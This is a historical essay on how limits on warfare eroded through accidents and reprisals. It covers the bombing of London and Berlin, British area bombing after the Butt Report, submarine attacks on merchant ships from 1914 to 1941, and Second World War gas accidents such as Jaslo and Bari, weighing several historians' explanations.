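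The dates do not prove this argument. Wang places Göring's order for the systematic bombing of London on September 2, before the talk of revenge but after both raids on Berlin, so the raids could still have influenced it. The invasion timetable is better evidence. Germany needed to defeat the RAF before it could land, the attacks on airfields had not done so, and disrupting the capital was an obvious next step.

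Sallagar also thinks that Germany would have bombed London anyway, but for a different reason. Hitler had threatened to invade Britain but did not dare to attempt it against the British fleet and air force, and he was losing prestige with each postponement. Destroying London might force Britain to give in, or at least distract the world from his failure to invade. In Sallagar's view, the Berlin raids gave Hitler an excuse that some historians have wrongly accepted as his real reason.

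These interpretations conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different decisions. The accident explains well why the RAF went to Berlin on August 25 rather than later, and Churchill's earlier plans explain why it could go so quickly. Neither does much to explain why Germany had thousands of tons of bombs ready for London in September. Germany may still have been acting partly in retaliation, but mostly for deliberate British raids since May.

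### If the bombs had missed London

Even if the German crews had found their targets on August 24, the RAF would have gone on bombing German industrial towns under the policy of May 15. Churchill would still have had a plan to bomb Berlin, due to be ready within a week. And German crews would have kept flying at night near London, a huge city they had orders to avoid.

Another mistake was therefore likely. If stray bombs had a 10% chance of hitting central London on any night, the chance of 30 nights passing without a hit would be about 4%. At 5% a night, it would be about 21%. These rates are invented, but they show that the limit depended on crews avoiding a common kind of error for weeks, so preventing one particular error would not have helped much.

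Hitler's decision is harder to predict. According to Sallagar, Hitler saw city bombing mainly as a psychological weapon to finish off an enemy that was already beaten. Without the raids on Berlin, he might have held it back until his invasion fleet was ready to sail, which it never was. Still, the invasion timetable and the failure of the attacks on the RAF would both have pushed him toward bombing London. Heavy bombing of the city would most likely have begun in September anyway, perhaps a week or two later.

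Even a delay that short could have mattered to the air battle, because Wang credits the switch to London with giving Fighter Command time to recover. The stray bombs may have affected that battle, which decided whether Germany could invade, more than they affected the limit against bombing cities, which was already failing.

### How inaccuracy widened the targets

British restraint was also eroding independently of anything Germany did. The RAF had hoped to hit particular targets in daylight. On December 18, 1939, German fighters shot down more than a third of 24 Wellington bombers near Wilhelmshaven, and Bomber Command soon moved most of its operations to the night. Darkness protected the crews, but they had no radar or radio aids, so they needed clear skies and moonlight to find their way. Over the next two years, Britain gradually widened its orders to permit bombing more of what the crews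 were actually hitting.

| Date | What British crews could bomb in Germany |
|---|---|
| Until May 1940 | Strictly military targets, such as warships, troops and bases |
| From May 1940 | Factories, fuel stocks and railways too, with reasonable care to avoid "undue" loss of civilian life |
| Autumn 1940 | A secondary target, if they could not find the main one |
| July 1941 | Railway centers in the Ruhr and Rhineland, with civilian morale as a second aim |
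| February 1942 | Industrial cities as such |

Under the rules of May 1940, crews who could not find their target had to bring their bombs home. By the autumn, they could bomb something else instead. The directive of July 9, 1941 went further. Its planners favored railway centers partly because workers' houses surrounded them, so bombs that missed the tracks would still do damage the RAF wanted.

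For a long time, nobody in London knew how large the errors were. Bomber Command relied mostly on its crews' accounts and usually counted a fire on the ground as a success. In August 1941, at the suggestion of Churchill's scientific adviser, the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt checked the crews' claims. The *Butt Report* drew on 633 photographs from 100 night raids that June and July.

Butt counted an aircraft as having reached its target if it came within five miles, an area of more than 75 square miles. An aircraft sent to bomb the Houses of Parliament could have bombed the suburb of Streatham and still been counted. Even so, only one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come that close. Over the Ruhr the figure was one in ten, and on nights with a new moon it was one in fifteen.

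Those figures left out the crews who admitted they had not attacked the target. When Butt included every aircraft that had set out, the overall success rate fell by a third. If the same reduction applied to the Ruhr, only about 7 in every 100 bombers sent there came within five miles of their targets. At that rate, ordering an attack on a particular factory had very little effect on where the bombs landed.

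Churchill called Butt's findings very serious. The RAF could return to daylight bombing and accept the losses, stop the campaign, or choose targets large enough to hit. In November 1941, after Bomber Command lost 21 of the 169 aircraft it had sent to Berlin in one night, the War Cabinet told Bomber Command to save its strength until spring. On February 14, 1942, a new directive made the industrial cities of the Ruhr and Rhineland the main targets. It is known as the *area bombing directive* because crews now aimed at built-up areas rather than particular installations within them.

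This change began before the Butt Report, which strengthened the case for it. The July directive had made civilian morale an official aim nearly six weeks before Butt finished. On July 10, the RAF had bombed the center of Aachen, including its shopping streets, and the War Cabinet's weekly summary described the raid as one of the most successful of the war. Sallagar concludes that when the Cabinet formally made morale the main aim in 1942, it was approving what Bomber Command was already doing.

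### What retaliation explains and what it does not

British orders still named military targets during the worst months of the Blitz, and the area bombing directive came nine months after the Blitz ended in May 1941. If Britain had simply been copying Germany, it would mostly have done the reverse, turning to area bombing in the autumn of 1940, when German raids were heaviest, and easing off after the Blitz. There was at least one exception in December 1940, when the RAF set out to burn the center of Mannheim, partly in reprisal, a month after a devastating raid on Coventry.

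American air force commanders had much less to avenge than the British, because no one was bombing American cities, but inaccuracy still pushed them toward area bombing. They arrived in Britain in 1942 committed to precise daylight attacks, with an advanced bombsight that had done very well in tests at home. Over Europe they met cloud, fighters and anti-aircraft fire, and Wang writes that repeated failures increasingly forced them to attack broader areas in 1943.

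Inaccuracy cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a government whose bombers keep missing can ground them or use them for something else. Legro notes that Britain could have used its aircraft against German submarines in the Atlantic. Britain kept bombing Germany because, after the fall of France, it had no army that could defeat Germany on the Continent, and Churchill wrote in July 1940 that he saw no other way to win.

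The RAF's leaders also had long-standing beliefs about how bombing affected morale, which Legro treats as the main reason Britain and Germany responded so differently to each other's raids. Hugh Trenchard, who led the service after the First World War, claimed that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times as great as the physical damage. Scharre and Lamberth found no evidence for the number, but anyone who believed it had less reason to worry about a bomb that missed a factory and hit nearby houses.

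Retaliation made area bombing easier to accept, though how much easier is uncertain. In an early London poll, 46% favored bombing German civilians and 46% opposed it, which Overy takes as a sign that many people did not want revenge. The historian Brett Holman argues in *A myth of the Blitz?*, on the blog Airminded, that later writers have seriously understated the demand for reprisals, which was common in newspaper letters and in official reports on public opinion. Overy told the historian Laurence Rees in an interview that by 1941 the Blitz had made ethical arguments seem irrelevant to most people, as long as the government described the bombing as an attack on Germany's ability to make war.

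The British public had little chance of telling a deliberate attack on civilians from a careless one. Overy maintains that Hitler rejected pure terror bombing even during the Blitz, and that so many people died because the targets were mostly ports with crowded housing around the docks and few good shelters. Scharre and Lamberth describe the same campaign as an attempt to terrorize civilians. Londoners in 1940 could judge only by the damage, and even historians with access to the German records still disagree about the intent.

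The slow pace also helped hide the change from the people responsible. Each new order went only a little beyond what crews were already doing, so ministers never had to choose between precise attacks on factories and the destruction of cities. Sallagar believes that when ministers approved the first raids on the Ruhr in May 1940, they thought they could stop the escalation whenever they liked.

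## Reprisal: submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1914 to 1941

In both world wars, Britain and Germany gradually gave up the limits on attacking merchant ships, and each usually defended its latest step as a response to the enemy's lawbreaking. Some steps followed mistakes by submarine captains, and others followed plans that naval staffs had made well in advance. Several of the most damaging steps came from attempts to protect merchant ships.

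### What the law required of a submarine

*Prize rules* are the traditional law on how a warship may treat an enemy merchant ship. The warship orders it to stop, sends men aboard to search it, and normally takes it to port, where a court decides whether the captors may keep it. Robertson's *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping* explains that the captors may sink the ship only in special circumstances, and only after moving the passengers, crew and ship's papers to a place of safety. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if land or another ship is close enough to make them safe. A merchant ship loses its protection if it persistently refuses to stop or resists the search.

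A cruiser could do all this without much danger, but a submarine first had to surface and give up the surprise it depended on. Otto Kranzbühler, the naval lawyer who defended Dönitz at Nuremberg, pointed out that a single shell was nearly always fatal to a submarine but usually did little harm to a merchant ship. Fenrick, in *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper*, quotes the argument at length and finds it better in some respects than the tribunal's own. A submarine also had no room for a liner's passengers and few men to spare to sail a captured ship home. It could follow the rules safely only when it met an unarmed ship with no aircraft or warships nearby.

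Robertson notes that calling an attack a reprisal amounts to admitting that it would be illegal if the enemy had not broken the law first. In principle, a reprisal leaves the rule in place and ends once the enemy complies. But this works only if both sides agree on who broke the law first. Otherwise, each reprisal looks like a new violation to its target, as retaliation did to the contrite players who disagreed about who was at fault.

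### Minefields and war zones

The first exchange of this kind concerned mines. In November 1914, Prime Minister Asquith told Parliament that Germany had been scattering mines across North Sea trade routes since the start of the war, in breach of the Hague Convention of 1907 (Hansard, 1914). He said Britain had laid none outside its own waters for two months, and had then responded with a minefield near the English Channel. When mines turned up off northern Ireland in late October, he inferred that a ship under a neutral flag must have laid them. Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area. The Admiralty's notice, held by the National Library of New Zealand, warned that from November 5 ships would cross a line from the Hebrides to Iceland at their own risk.

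Britain presented the military area as protection against illegal mining, but it also served an existing plan to cut off German trade. Asquith said in the same answer that the navy interfered with shipping solely to keep useful goods from reaching the enemy.

Germany replied with its own zone on February 4, 1915. The German Admiralty (1915) announced that from February 18 its forces would destroy every enemy merchant ship in the waters around Britain and Ireland, and that they could not always protect the people aboard. It warned that neutral ships would also be in danger, because Britain had ordered its own ships to fly neutral flags and submarines might attack neutral ships by mistake.

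In *The Ambassador in Germany (Gerard) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador in Berlin forwarded the German government's defense of this zone. Germany accused Britain of trying to starve its civilians and said it wanted to force Britain to obey the law of naval warfare. It promised to draw the "necessary conclusions" if the United States got food and raw materials through the blockade. Germany thus presented the zone as a reprisal with clear terms for ending it. But German naval officers had proposed a submarine campaign against trade before Britain closed the North Sea, and the British measure mainly gave them a case for reprisal that helped win over a government worried about angering neutral countries.

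### Guns, ramming and decoys

Britain had also planned before the war to arm merchant ships, to defend them against German surface raiders rather than submarines. It assured Washington that these ships would fire only if an enemy fired on them first, and the State Department agreed that they were still merchant ships. But a gun that could hold off a raider could also sink a surfaced submarine. Germany argued in its February 1915 note that its captains could not search most ships, because a disguised British ship might destroy them while they tried.

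That same month, the British Admiralty told merchant captains to steer straight at submarines that approached with hostile intent. Captain Charles Fryatt of the steamer *Brussels* did so in March 1915. The Germans captured him the following year and shot him as a civilian who had attacked a warship.

The British navy also sent out decoys, which looked like merchant ships but carried hidden guns and naval crews. On August 19, 1915, the decoy *Baralong* approached a submarine that had stopped a British steamer. The *Baralong* flew the American flag until just before it opened fire. It sank the submarine, and the British crew then killed German survivors.

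Even a few decoys could change how submarines behaved. Suppose, for illustration, that one ship in 50 would sink a submarine that surfaced to stop it. A captain who stopped 50 ships would have about a 36% chance of surviving (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), so he might stop giving warnings even if nearly every ship he met was harmless. In February 1916, Germany announced in a memorandum that it would treat armed merchant ships as belligerents (listed in Office of the Historian, *German memorandum of February 10, 1916*, 1916).

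### The pauses of 1915 and 1916

The worst sinkings of this period made Germany more careful, at least for a while. On May 7, 1915, a German submarine off Ireland torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania* without warning, killing nearly 1,200 people, including 128 Americans. The captain fired deliberately and inside the declared zone, so the sinking followed from German policy and was not an accident in the sense used here. After American protests, Germany secretly ordered its captains to spare large passenger liners. In August, a captain broke that order by sinking the *Arabic*, and claimed the liner had tried to ram his submarine. Germany then promised publicly not to sink liners without warning unless they resisted or tried to escape, and soon withdrew most of its submarines from the waters west of Britain.

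Attacks increased again in early 1916. In March, a U-boat captain torpedoed the French passenger steamer *Sussex*, apparently believing it was a minelayer. President Wilson threatened to break off relations, and in May Germany promised to follow prize rules for all merchant ships. Germany again attached a condition, reserving its freedom of action if the United States failed to make Britain obey the law too. Wilson accepted the promise but not the condition.

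Germany largely kept this promise for almost nine months. It then announced that unrestricted submarine warfare would start on February 1, 1917, although no new incident at sea had prompted the decision. The chief of the naval staff, Admiral Holtzendorff, had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months, before American help could matter. Germany still blamed the British blockade in public, but it had based the decision on this forecast. The forecast was wrong, and the United States entered the war in April.

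### A rule without a definition

After the war, Britain proposed abolishing the submarine. Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II* describes how the other powers at the Washington conference of 1921–22 condemned Germany's use of submarines but wanted to keep their own. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes read out an American report predicting that the public would bring down any administration that tried to approve unlimited submarine warfare.

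The Italian delegate suggested defining "merchant ship". Elihu Root, a former American secretary of state, objected that no term in international law was better understood and that a definition would only weaken it. The conference therefore left open whether a merchant ship with a gun, or one under naval orders, still counted as one. Root's draft treaty also banned using submarines against trade, on the grounds that this could not be done without breaking the law. France refused to ratify the treaty, and it never took effect.

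The London rules of 1930 and 1936 dropped the ban and applied prize rules to submarines. They did not define a merchant ship either, or mention war zones. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Down Went McGinty*, an American critic complained that the treaty let submarines torpedo a merchant ship merely for fleeing, though flight had previously justified only capture. Governments still joined readily. Robertson counts 48 parties by 1939, including every country that later fought in the Second World War except Romania. Germany was the first to accept the signatories' invitation to join the 1936 protocol, according to *Submarine and Place of Safety*.

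They also seemed to take the rules seriously. When submarines sank neutral merchant ships without warning during the Spanish Civil War, several European powers agreed at Nyon to attack and, if possible, destroy the submarines responsible. Germany and Italy, which were helping Franco, did not take part.

### Six weeks in 1939

Britain had prepared its response to a breach before the war began. In a 1938 handbook, the Admiralty allowed merchant captains to fire first on a submarine, warship or aircraft if the enemy started sinking merchant ships without warning. They could fire even before it had attacked or ordered them to stop, if this would keep it from getting into a good attacking position. Mallison and Mallison report that captains were told in later instructions that the enemy had adopted a policy of sinking without warning.

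The *Athenia* sank on the first evening of Britain's war with Germany, about 250 miles northwest of Ireland. Legro thinks the ship should have been easy to recognize, because the evening was clear and the submarine came within 800 yards. Lemp, the submarine's commander, said the liner was zigzagging and showing no lights, but neither was true. Legro attributes his error largely to aggressive training.

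Britain called the attack intentional. Germany could not have persuaded Britain otherwise, because its own leaders did not know what had happened. Hitler and his navy chief, Erich Raeder, were convinced that no German submarine could have been responsible. They learned the truth only when Lemp returned at the end of September, and then kept it secret. Britain might have treated the sinking as an accident if Germany had admitted it and apologized, but Germany never did either.

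In Germany, the accident at first had the opposite effect and made the government more cautious, as a notorious sinking had in 1915. Hitler forbade attacks on any passenger ship. Fear that another incident would provoke foreign opposition also kept the navy from fully approving the staff officer's proposal to sink darkened ships without warning.

This caution did not last, because submariners were already complaining about the British response. Britain was arming its merchant ships, escorting many of them in convoys, and ordering them to report the position of any submarine they saw. On October 1, it announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible. On October 17, 44 days after the *Athenia* sank, Germany ordered its submarines to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning.

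It is hard to say how much the *Athenia* contributed to that order. Its sinking gave Britain early evidence that Germany was sinking ships without warning, which was the handbook's condition for firing first. But Britain had written the handbook beforehand and would surely have used convoys, as it had in the previous war. The German submarine service also wanted more freedom. Dönitz said at Nuremberg that he had trained his crews to attack trade under prize rules, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*. Legro doubts that the rules were a real part of that training, since the navy had to explain them to the crews on the eve of war. Without Lemp's mistake, the German order would probably still have come, perhaps some weeks later.

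### A British submarine that kept the rules

On December 12, 1939, the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. By then, Germany had been attacking British ships without warning for eight weeks. The *Salmon* surfaced anyway and ordered the liner to stop, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The *Salmon*'s captain reported that he had no special orders about the *Bremen* and felt bound by international law, which the navy had firmly impressed on submarine commanders at the start of the war.

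The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it without surfacing. The *Salmon*'s captain made the reverse of Lemp's mistake by sparing a legitimate target. In doing so he exposed his submarine to the aircraft, and submariners disliked the rules because they created this kind of danger.

The encounter shows that clear orders could keep a navy to the rule even after its enemy had stopped following it. It is weaker evidence that Britain would have kept the rule at a serious military disadvantage. British surface ships had already cleared much of Germany's trade from the seas, so British submarines had little to gain from attacking it. When Germany invaded Norway in April 1940 and its supply ships became important targets, Britain changed its orders. Its submarines off Jutland could then attack German ships without warning by day, and any ship, including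 neutral ones, by night.

### The American order of 1941

The United States abandoned its position faster than either of them, and no submarine accident came first. According to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, Admiral Harold Stark ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan at 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on December 7, 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. American submarines were carrying printed instructions requiring them to follow the London rules.

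In the semi-official American history, Theodore Roscoe calls the order a reprisal but adds that military necessity mattered more. Japan had attacked a naval base, not merchant ships, so the new policy was hardly a response in kind. Fenrick cites a study in which the historian Talbott argues that the US Navy had made its decision some time before Pearl Harbor, once it had built long-range submarines and chosen a strategy of economic warfare. Joel Holwitt, an American submarine officer, reaches a similar conclusion in a 2009 book. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, the book demolishes the common view that the navy turned to unrestricted warfare only because of Pearl Harbor. The attack may have determined when the policy began, but the navy had already planned it.

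Hughes's prediction about American opinion was also wrong, since no administration fell. Kranzbühler argued at Nuremberg that modern warfare forces navies into methods that they first excuse as reprisals and later use without any excuse. He was defending a client, but his argument fits the history of war zones fairly well. In 1914 and 1915 Britain and Germany each cited the other's crimes to justify their war zones, while in 1941 the United States acted without such a justification, through a short secret message.

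### How defense removed the protection

Tit-for-tat explains little of this, because in 1939 Britain answered German sinkings with measures to make its own ships harder to sink, not with similar attacks. Each measure was reasonable on its own but gave submarine captains another reason not to surface. As captains stopped surfacing, merchant ships needed more escorts and more warning of where the submarines were.

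To show how far these measures had stretched the category of merchant ship, Kranzbühler imagined a fast 20,000-ton ship escorted by a slow trawler with two guns. Lawyers usually treated a ship in an enemy convoy as resisting, so a submarine could sink it without warning. But if the ship carried those guns itself and could sail at full speed, the prosecution wanted the submarine to surface and wait for the ship to fire first. He thought the order to report submarines was even more damaging, because a radio message could bring aircraft within minutes. In his view, a ship under that order was taking part in the fighting for its whole voyage, even if it never met a submarine.

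The Nuremberg tribunal accepted much of this in 1946. It refused to convict Dönitz for attacks on British armed merchant ships, because Britain had armed them, escorted them, told them to ram submarines, and used them in its naval intelligence network. It convicted him of having neutral ships sunk without warning in the German zones and of breaking the rules on rescue, but his ten-year sentence rested on another charge. The tribunal did not punish him for these breaches because Britain had ordered its submarines to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, and Admiral Nimitz had stated that the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

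Mallison and Mallison think the tribunal was wrong about the neutrals. They conclude that no genuinely neutral traffic remained in the Atlantic zones. From the summer of 1940, neutral ships needed a British warrant to use any port in the British Commonwealth, and many sailed in British convoys. Mallison and Mallison may be right about the ships' role, but their conclusion means that neutral crews lost their protection partly because of British pressure to help, which they could not easily refuse.

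Survivors lost protection as well. In September 1942, a German submarine sank the British troopship *Laconia* and discovered that it had been carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners. The submarine's captain called for help by radio in plain language and promised not to attack any ship that came. Four days later, an American bomber attacked the submarine while it was towing lifeboats. The next day Dönitz forbade his captains to rescue survivors and told them to be harsh. He justified this harshness at sea by the bombing of German cities, in which he said the enemy had no regard for women and children.

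### Whether usefulness alone would have been enough

A simpler explanation is that navies attacked merchant ships because it worked. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it. The legal scholar Julius Stone argued that countries without a strong surface fleet would never leave enemy trade alone while stronger navies destroyed theirs. Fenrick adds that the London rules, read literally, favored surface powers such as Britain. On this view, the guns, decoys and mistaken attacks affected only when navies abandoned restraint.

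The pauses of 1915 and 1916 partly support this explanation. Germany gave way when it had only a few dozen submarines and could not hope to defeat Britain with them. Its leaders kept the promise of May 1916 only as long as they thought it was worth more than sinking the ships it spared. By early 1917 Germany had more than 100 submarines, its admirals promised a quick victory, and American protests no longer stopped it.

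But the pauses also show that Germany's decisions did not depend only on how useful the attacks were. The navy wanted to attack without warning throughout 1916, and the government stopped it for months because the United States might enter the war. Prize rules greatly limited sinkings, but submarines could still do serious damage under them. German submarines sank more than 300,000 tons of shipping a month in the last months of 1916 while mostly following the rules, and more than 800,000 tons in April 1917 after abandoning them.

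Military usefulness explains the events of 1939 less well. Germany had 26 ocean-going submarines, of which only about a third could be on patrol at once, and Dönitz thought he needed 300. Legro finds that Germany expected no significant strategic advantage from unrestricted attacks at the start of the war. It still gave up the limit in six weeks. The British countermeasures help explain the speed, because they made following the rules more dangerous just as Germany's submariners were asking to drop them.

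Fear of the United States, rather than trust in Britain, held Germany back in 1916. Similar caution protected Soviet ships in the Pacific, where the Soviet Union stayed neutral until August 1945. Japan had good reason to avoid a Soviet attack, and it let these ships sail between Siberia and North America even though they carried supplies to a country fighting its ally Germany. American submarines sank a few of them by mistake, including the *Transbalt* in June 1945, but continued to spare the rest.

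## Accidents that did not end restraint: poison gas and incidents at sea

During the Second World War, gas killed and injured people in several incidents that might have started a gas war. One began with a booby trap, others with explosions in ships and depots, and some were only reports from distant fronts. Each time, officials called the incident an accident, doubted the evidence, or tried to keep it quiet.

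### The bridge at Jaslo

The gas at Jaslo, in southern Poland, came from a trap that retreating Polish troops had left on a bridge in September 1939. *The Poles & Gas Warfare* (1939), an article in New Zealand's Evening Post, repeats the account of a German officer who later showed the bridge to reporters from neutral countries. He said the Poles had tried to blow up the bridge but had made only three holes in it, and had put a mine wired to barrels in the largest hole. The first German engineer to move a barrel died, and the gas injured men who came to continue the work the next day. The reporters heard that four soldiers had died. The German embassy in Washington reported two dead and twelve injured, according to the Evening Post's *Allegation Against Poles* (1939).

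Staehelin, a Swiss professor, examined nine of the soldiers and diagnosed mustard gas poisoning, but found no evidence of how they had been poisoned. The Gisborne Herald's *Nazi Poison Gas Lie* (1939) reports that he complained about German pamphlets presenting him as a witness to Polish gas warfare.

These pamphlets complicate Legro's account, in which General Halder stopped the German Foreign Ministry from using Jaslo for propaganda. Halder's objection cannot have had much effect, because Germany publicly accused Poland on September 17 and claimed in October that Britain had supplied the gas. The British War Office denied the claim (Evening Post, *No Gas Supplied to Poland*, 1939). But the September statement also promised that German forces would keep to humane warfare. Germany used the incident to discredit its enemies, but not to justify gas attacks of its own.

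General Ochsner, who headed German chemical warfare, called the finding that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack "a great relief to us". Legro thinks the Germans reached that finding more through hope than investigation. They also had little to gain from retaliating, because Poland was almost beaten and its ally Britain had gas too.

### Reports that officials preferred to ignore

In late 1940, the British War Office heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia. The commander in the Middle East suggested threatening to retaliate. The War Office refused, because Britain might not carry out the threat, and Germany might then conclude that Britain feared a gas war. If Italy did use gas, British officials were not to publicize it.

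By July 1942, reports left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. The British Army wanted to ignore the reports because retaliation might lead Japan to use gas freely in India, which was vulnerable. In June 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. Ignoring the attacks helped keep Britain out of a gas war but did not protect the Chinese, who had no gas of their own to deter Japan.

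Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would answer a German gas attack on Soviet forces. This alarmed the chiefs of staff because Britain had no way to check a Soviet report of such an attack, so a false report could have drawn Britain into a gas war.

German commanders were just as reluctant to believe reports of Soviet gas attacks. In the summer of 1941, they received five such reports, and twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The commanders decided that they lacked objective evidence, conceded that one gas bomb might have fallen, and took no further action.

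### The explosion at Bari

The worst gas accident of the war resulted from the Allies' decision to ship mustard bombs to Italy in 1943. They feared that Hitler might use gas there and wanted to be ready to retaliate. *The Chemical Warfare Service* (Kleber and Birdsell, 1966), the US Army's official history, concludes that the stocks arrived too soon. Allied troops found no clear sign that Germany intended to use gas.

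The American ship *John Harvey* reached the Italian port of Bari on November 28 with 2,000 mustard bombs of 100 pounds each. According to the Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015), few people knew about the cargo, so the port gave the ship no priority for unloading. German bombers attacked on the evening of December 2. Burning debris from a neighboring ship set fire to the *John Harvey*, which blew up and killed everyone on board. Mustard mixed with the smoke and the oil on the water, where many sailors were swimming.

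Hospital staff did not know about the gas and left men in their soaked clothes. The Naval Historical Society of Australia writes that people suspected the Germans of using gas until a bomb casing with American markings turned up on the harbor bed. Without it, the Allies might have blamed Germany for their own gas.

Sources disagree about the number of dead. The Military Health System counts 628 mustard casualties among servicemen and merchant seamen, of whom 69 died in the first two weeks. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Naval Armed Guard at Bari, Italy* gives the same figures but attributes the deaths to gas "in whole or in part". The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives 617 casualties and about 100 deaths. Legro writes that some 1,000 civilians also died, but this probably confuses deaths with casualties, which normally include the injured. The Military Health System conservatively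 estimates that there were about 1,000 civilian casualties of all kinds in the raid. Nobody counted the civilians who died from gas, and many people fled the city without treatment.

The Allies imposed strict censorship and allowed medical reports to describe the injuries only in general terms. Churchill was especially insistent on secrecy because he thought the news would give Germany a propaganda victory. His insistence may have caused deaths, since civilians who had not heard about the gas did not know to seek treatment. When the Allies could no longer keep the secret, their chiefs of staff prepared a statement that admitted the accident and repeated that the Allies would use gas only if the enemy used it first.

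Legro contrasts this cover-up with Britain's quick retaliation for the stray German bombs on London. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the gas at Bari was American, so the Allies had no German gas attack to avenge. The greater danger was that Germany would see the cargo as a sign that the Allies planned to use gas first.

A gas release at Anzio, south of Rome, is a closer test. A German shell hit an Allied depot, and a cloud of gas drifted toward the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German officer believed him, although a trick would have put his troops in serious trouble. The story comes from a British official who worked on political warfare, and some details are uncertain. Legro dates it to 1943, but the Allies did not land at Anzio until January 1944.

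In the last months of the war, the German army moved its gas away from the advancing Allies instead of destroying it, to avoid giving them a pretext. On April 18, 1945, an accident at a depot in central Germany contaminated the surrounding 20 kilometers. The army wanted to stop the transfers and tell the Allies where the depots were, but Hitler refused. The Allies still did not use gas.

### Four explanations and seven cases

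Legro compares four explanations of why some accidents lead to escalation and others do not. *Friction* is the Prussian general Clausewitz's term for the way chance, fear and confusion upset plans in war. It implies that limits are most likely to fail where operations are complex, fighting is intense, and information is poor. The *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. It makes escalation likely when striking first brings a large advantage, or when a side could lose its weapons by waiting.

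Standard organization theory assumes that all armed forces want freedom to act and prefer to attack. An accident should therefore lead to wider use of a forbidden kind of warfare wherever armed forces have plans and trained units for it.

Legro's own explanation is *military culture*, an armed force's beliefs about the right way to fight. Officers whose service favors a weapon will treat an enemy accident as deliberate, publicize it, and point out the advantages of responding. If the weapon does not fit their way of fighting, they will accept, almost regardless of the evidence, that the incident was an accident. They will try to reassure the enemy and keep their own propagandists quiet.

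The table gives Legro's judgment of whether each explanation predicted an accident or escalation, and whether one occurred.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Standard organization theory | Military culture | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German submarine and the *Athenia* | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British submarine and the *Oxley* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British submarine and the *Bremen* | No | No | Yes | No | No |
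| British bombing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German bombing | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| British use of gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| German use of gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Military culture correctly predicts the outcome in all seven cases, and standard organization theory does so in three. Friction and the security dilemma make clear predictions in six cases, and each is right in two.

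On September 10, 1939, a British submarine torpedoed another British submarine, the *Oxley*, by mistake. The sinking broke no norm, but Legro uses it to argue that training shapes even the mistakes that crews make. British submariners had learned to attack warships and other submarines, while German submariners had learned to attack merchant ships.

The other three explanations fail most strikingly on gas. Britain and Germany were both ready to use it, and Ochsner thought the attacker had the advantage because it could choose the time and place. Legro attributes the restraint to both armies' dislike of gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who had come with gas in the First World War, and tended to look down on technical specialists. In a German offensive, gas would have clogged the supply lines with equipment and casualties who needed intensive care. In 1942, Hugh Dowding,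 who had led Britain's Fighter Command, wrote in a draft article that Britain should drop mustard gas on Germany. The chiefs of staff made him remove the sentence.

Legro (1996), in *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, calls wartime decisions about force "least likely cases" for a theory of this kind. Most scholars would expect military advantage to matter much more than an organization's habits when a country is fighting for survival.

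### Fear, low value and a clear line

Scharre and Lamberth offer a simpler explanation: both sides had large stocks of gas, and neither expected to win by using it. In 1915, nobody knew how useful gas would be, and armies were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches. They fired 66 million gas shells during the First World War, but gas killed only about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome. By 1939, commanders expected gas attacks mainly to bring retaliation in kind.

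Scharre and Lamberth build on work by two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts lists six features of a weapon that affect whether states can regulate it, such as how effective it is, how widely armies have deployed it, and whether military hospitals can treat the wounds. Crootof lists eight factors that affect whether a ban succeeds, such as whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether anything else could do the same job, and how clear the ban is. Both regard effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

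Gas did have some military use, however, because soldiers who expect a gas attack have to fight in masks, which restrict their view, make breathing difficult, and spoil their aim. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that for most states, the fear of retaliation and the added suffering outweighed this advantage. They note that Germany used gas extensively during the Second World War, including to murder people in the Holocaust, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

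The "no gas" threshold also made restraint easier to maintain, as Schelling argued. Lamberth and Scharre add in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that rules are harder to keep if soldiers can easily break them by accident. Bomber crews often broke limits on bombing this way, but most gas bombs stayed in storage, so governments had far fewer gas accidents to overlook.

### Where the explanations disagree

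We cannot determine from the gas incidents which of these explanations is right, because gas was at once unpopular with officers, of doubtful value, likely to bring retaliation, and behind a clear threshold. Legro's comparison doesn't resolve the question either, since none of the four explanations he compares covers fear of retaliation. The security dilemma comes closest, but it concerns the temptation to strike first. As Legro acknowledges, a country did not have to use its gas before the enemy destroyed it. The victim of a surprise attack could still retaliate, which gave both sides a reason to hold back.

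Fear of retaliation could also explain why Britain refused to accept the evidence from China in June 1944. The refusal seems to support Legro, because India was no longer at risk, but Allied troops had landed in Normandy three weeks earlier. A gas war with Japan might have spread to Europe, where the crowded landing beaches would have been an easy target.

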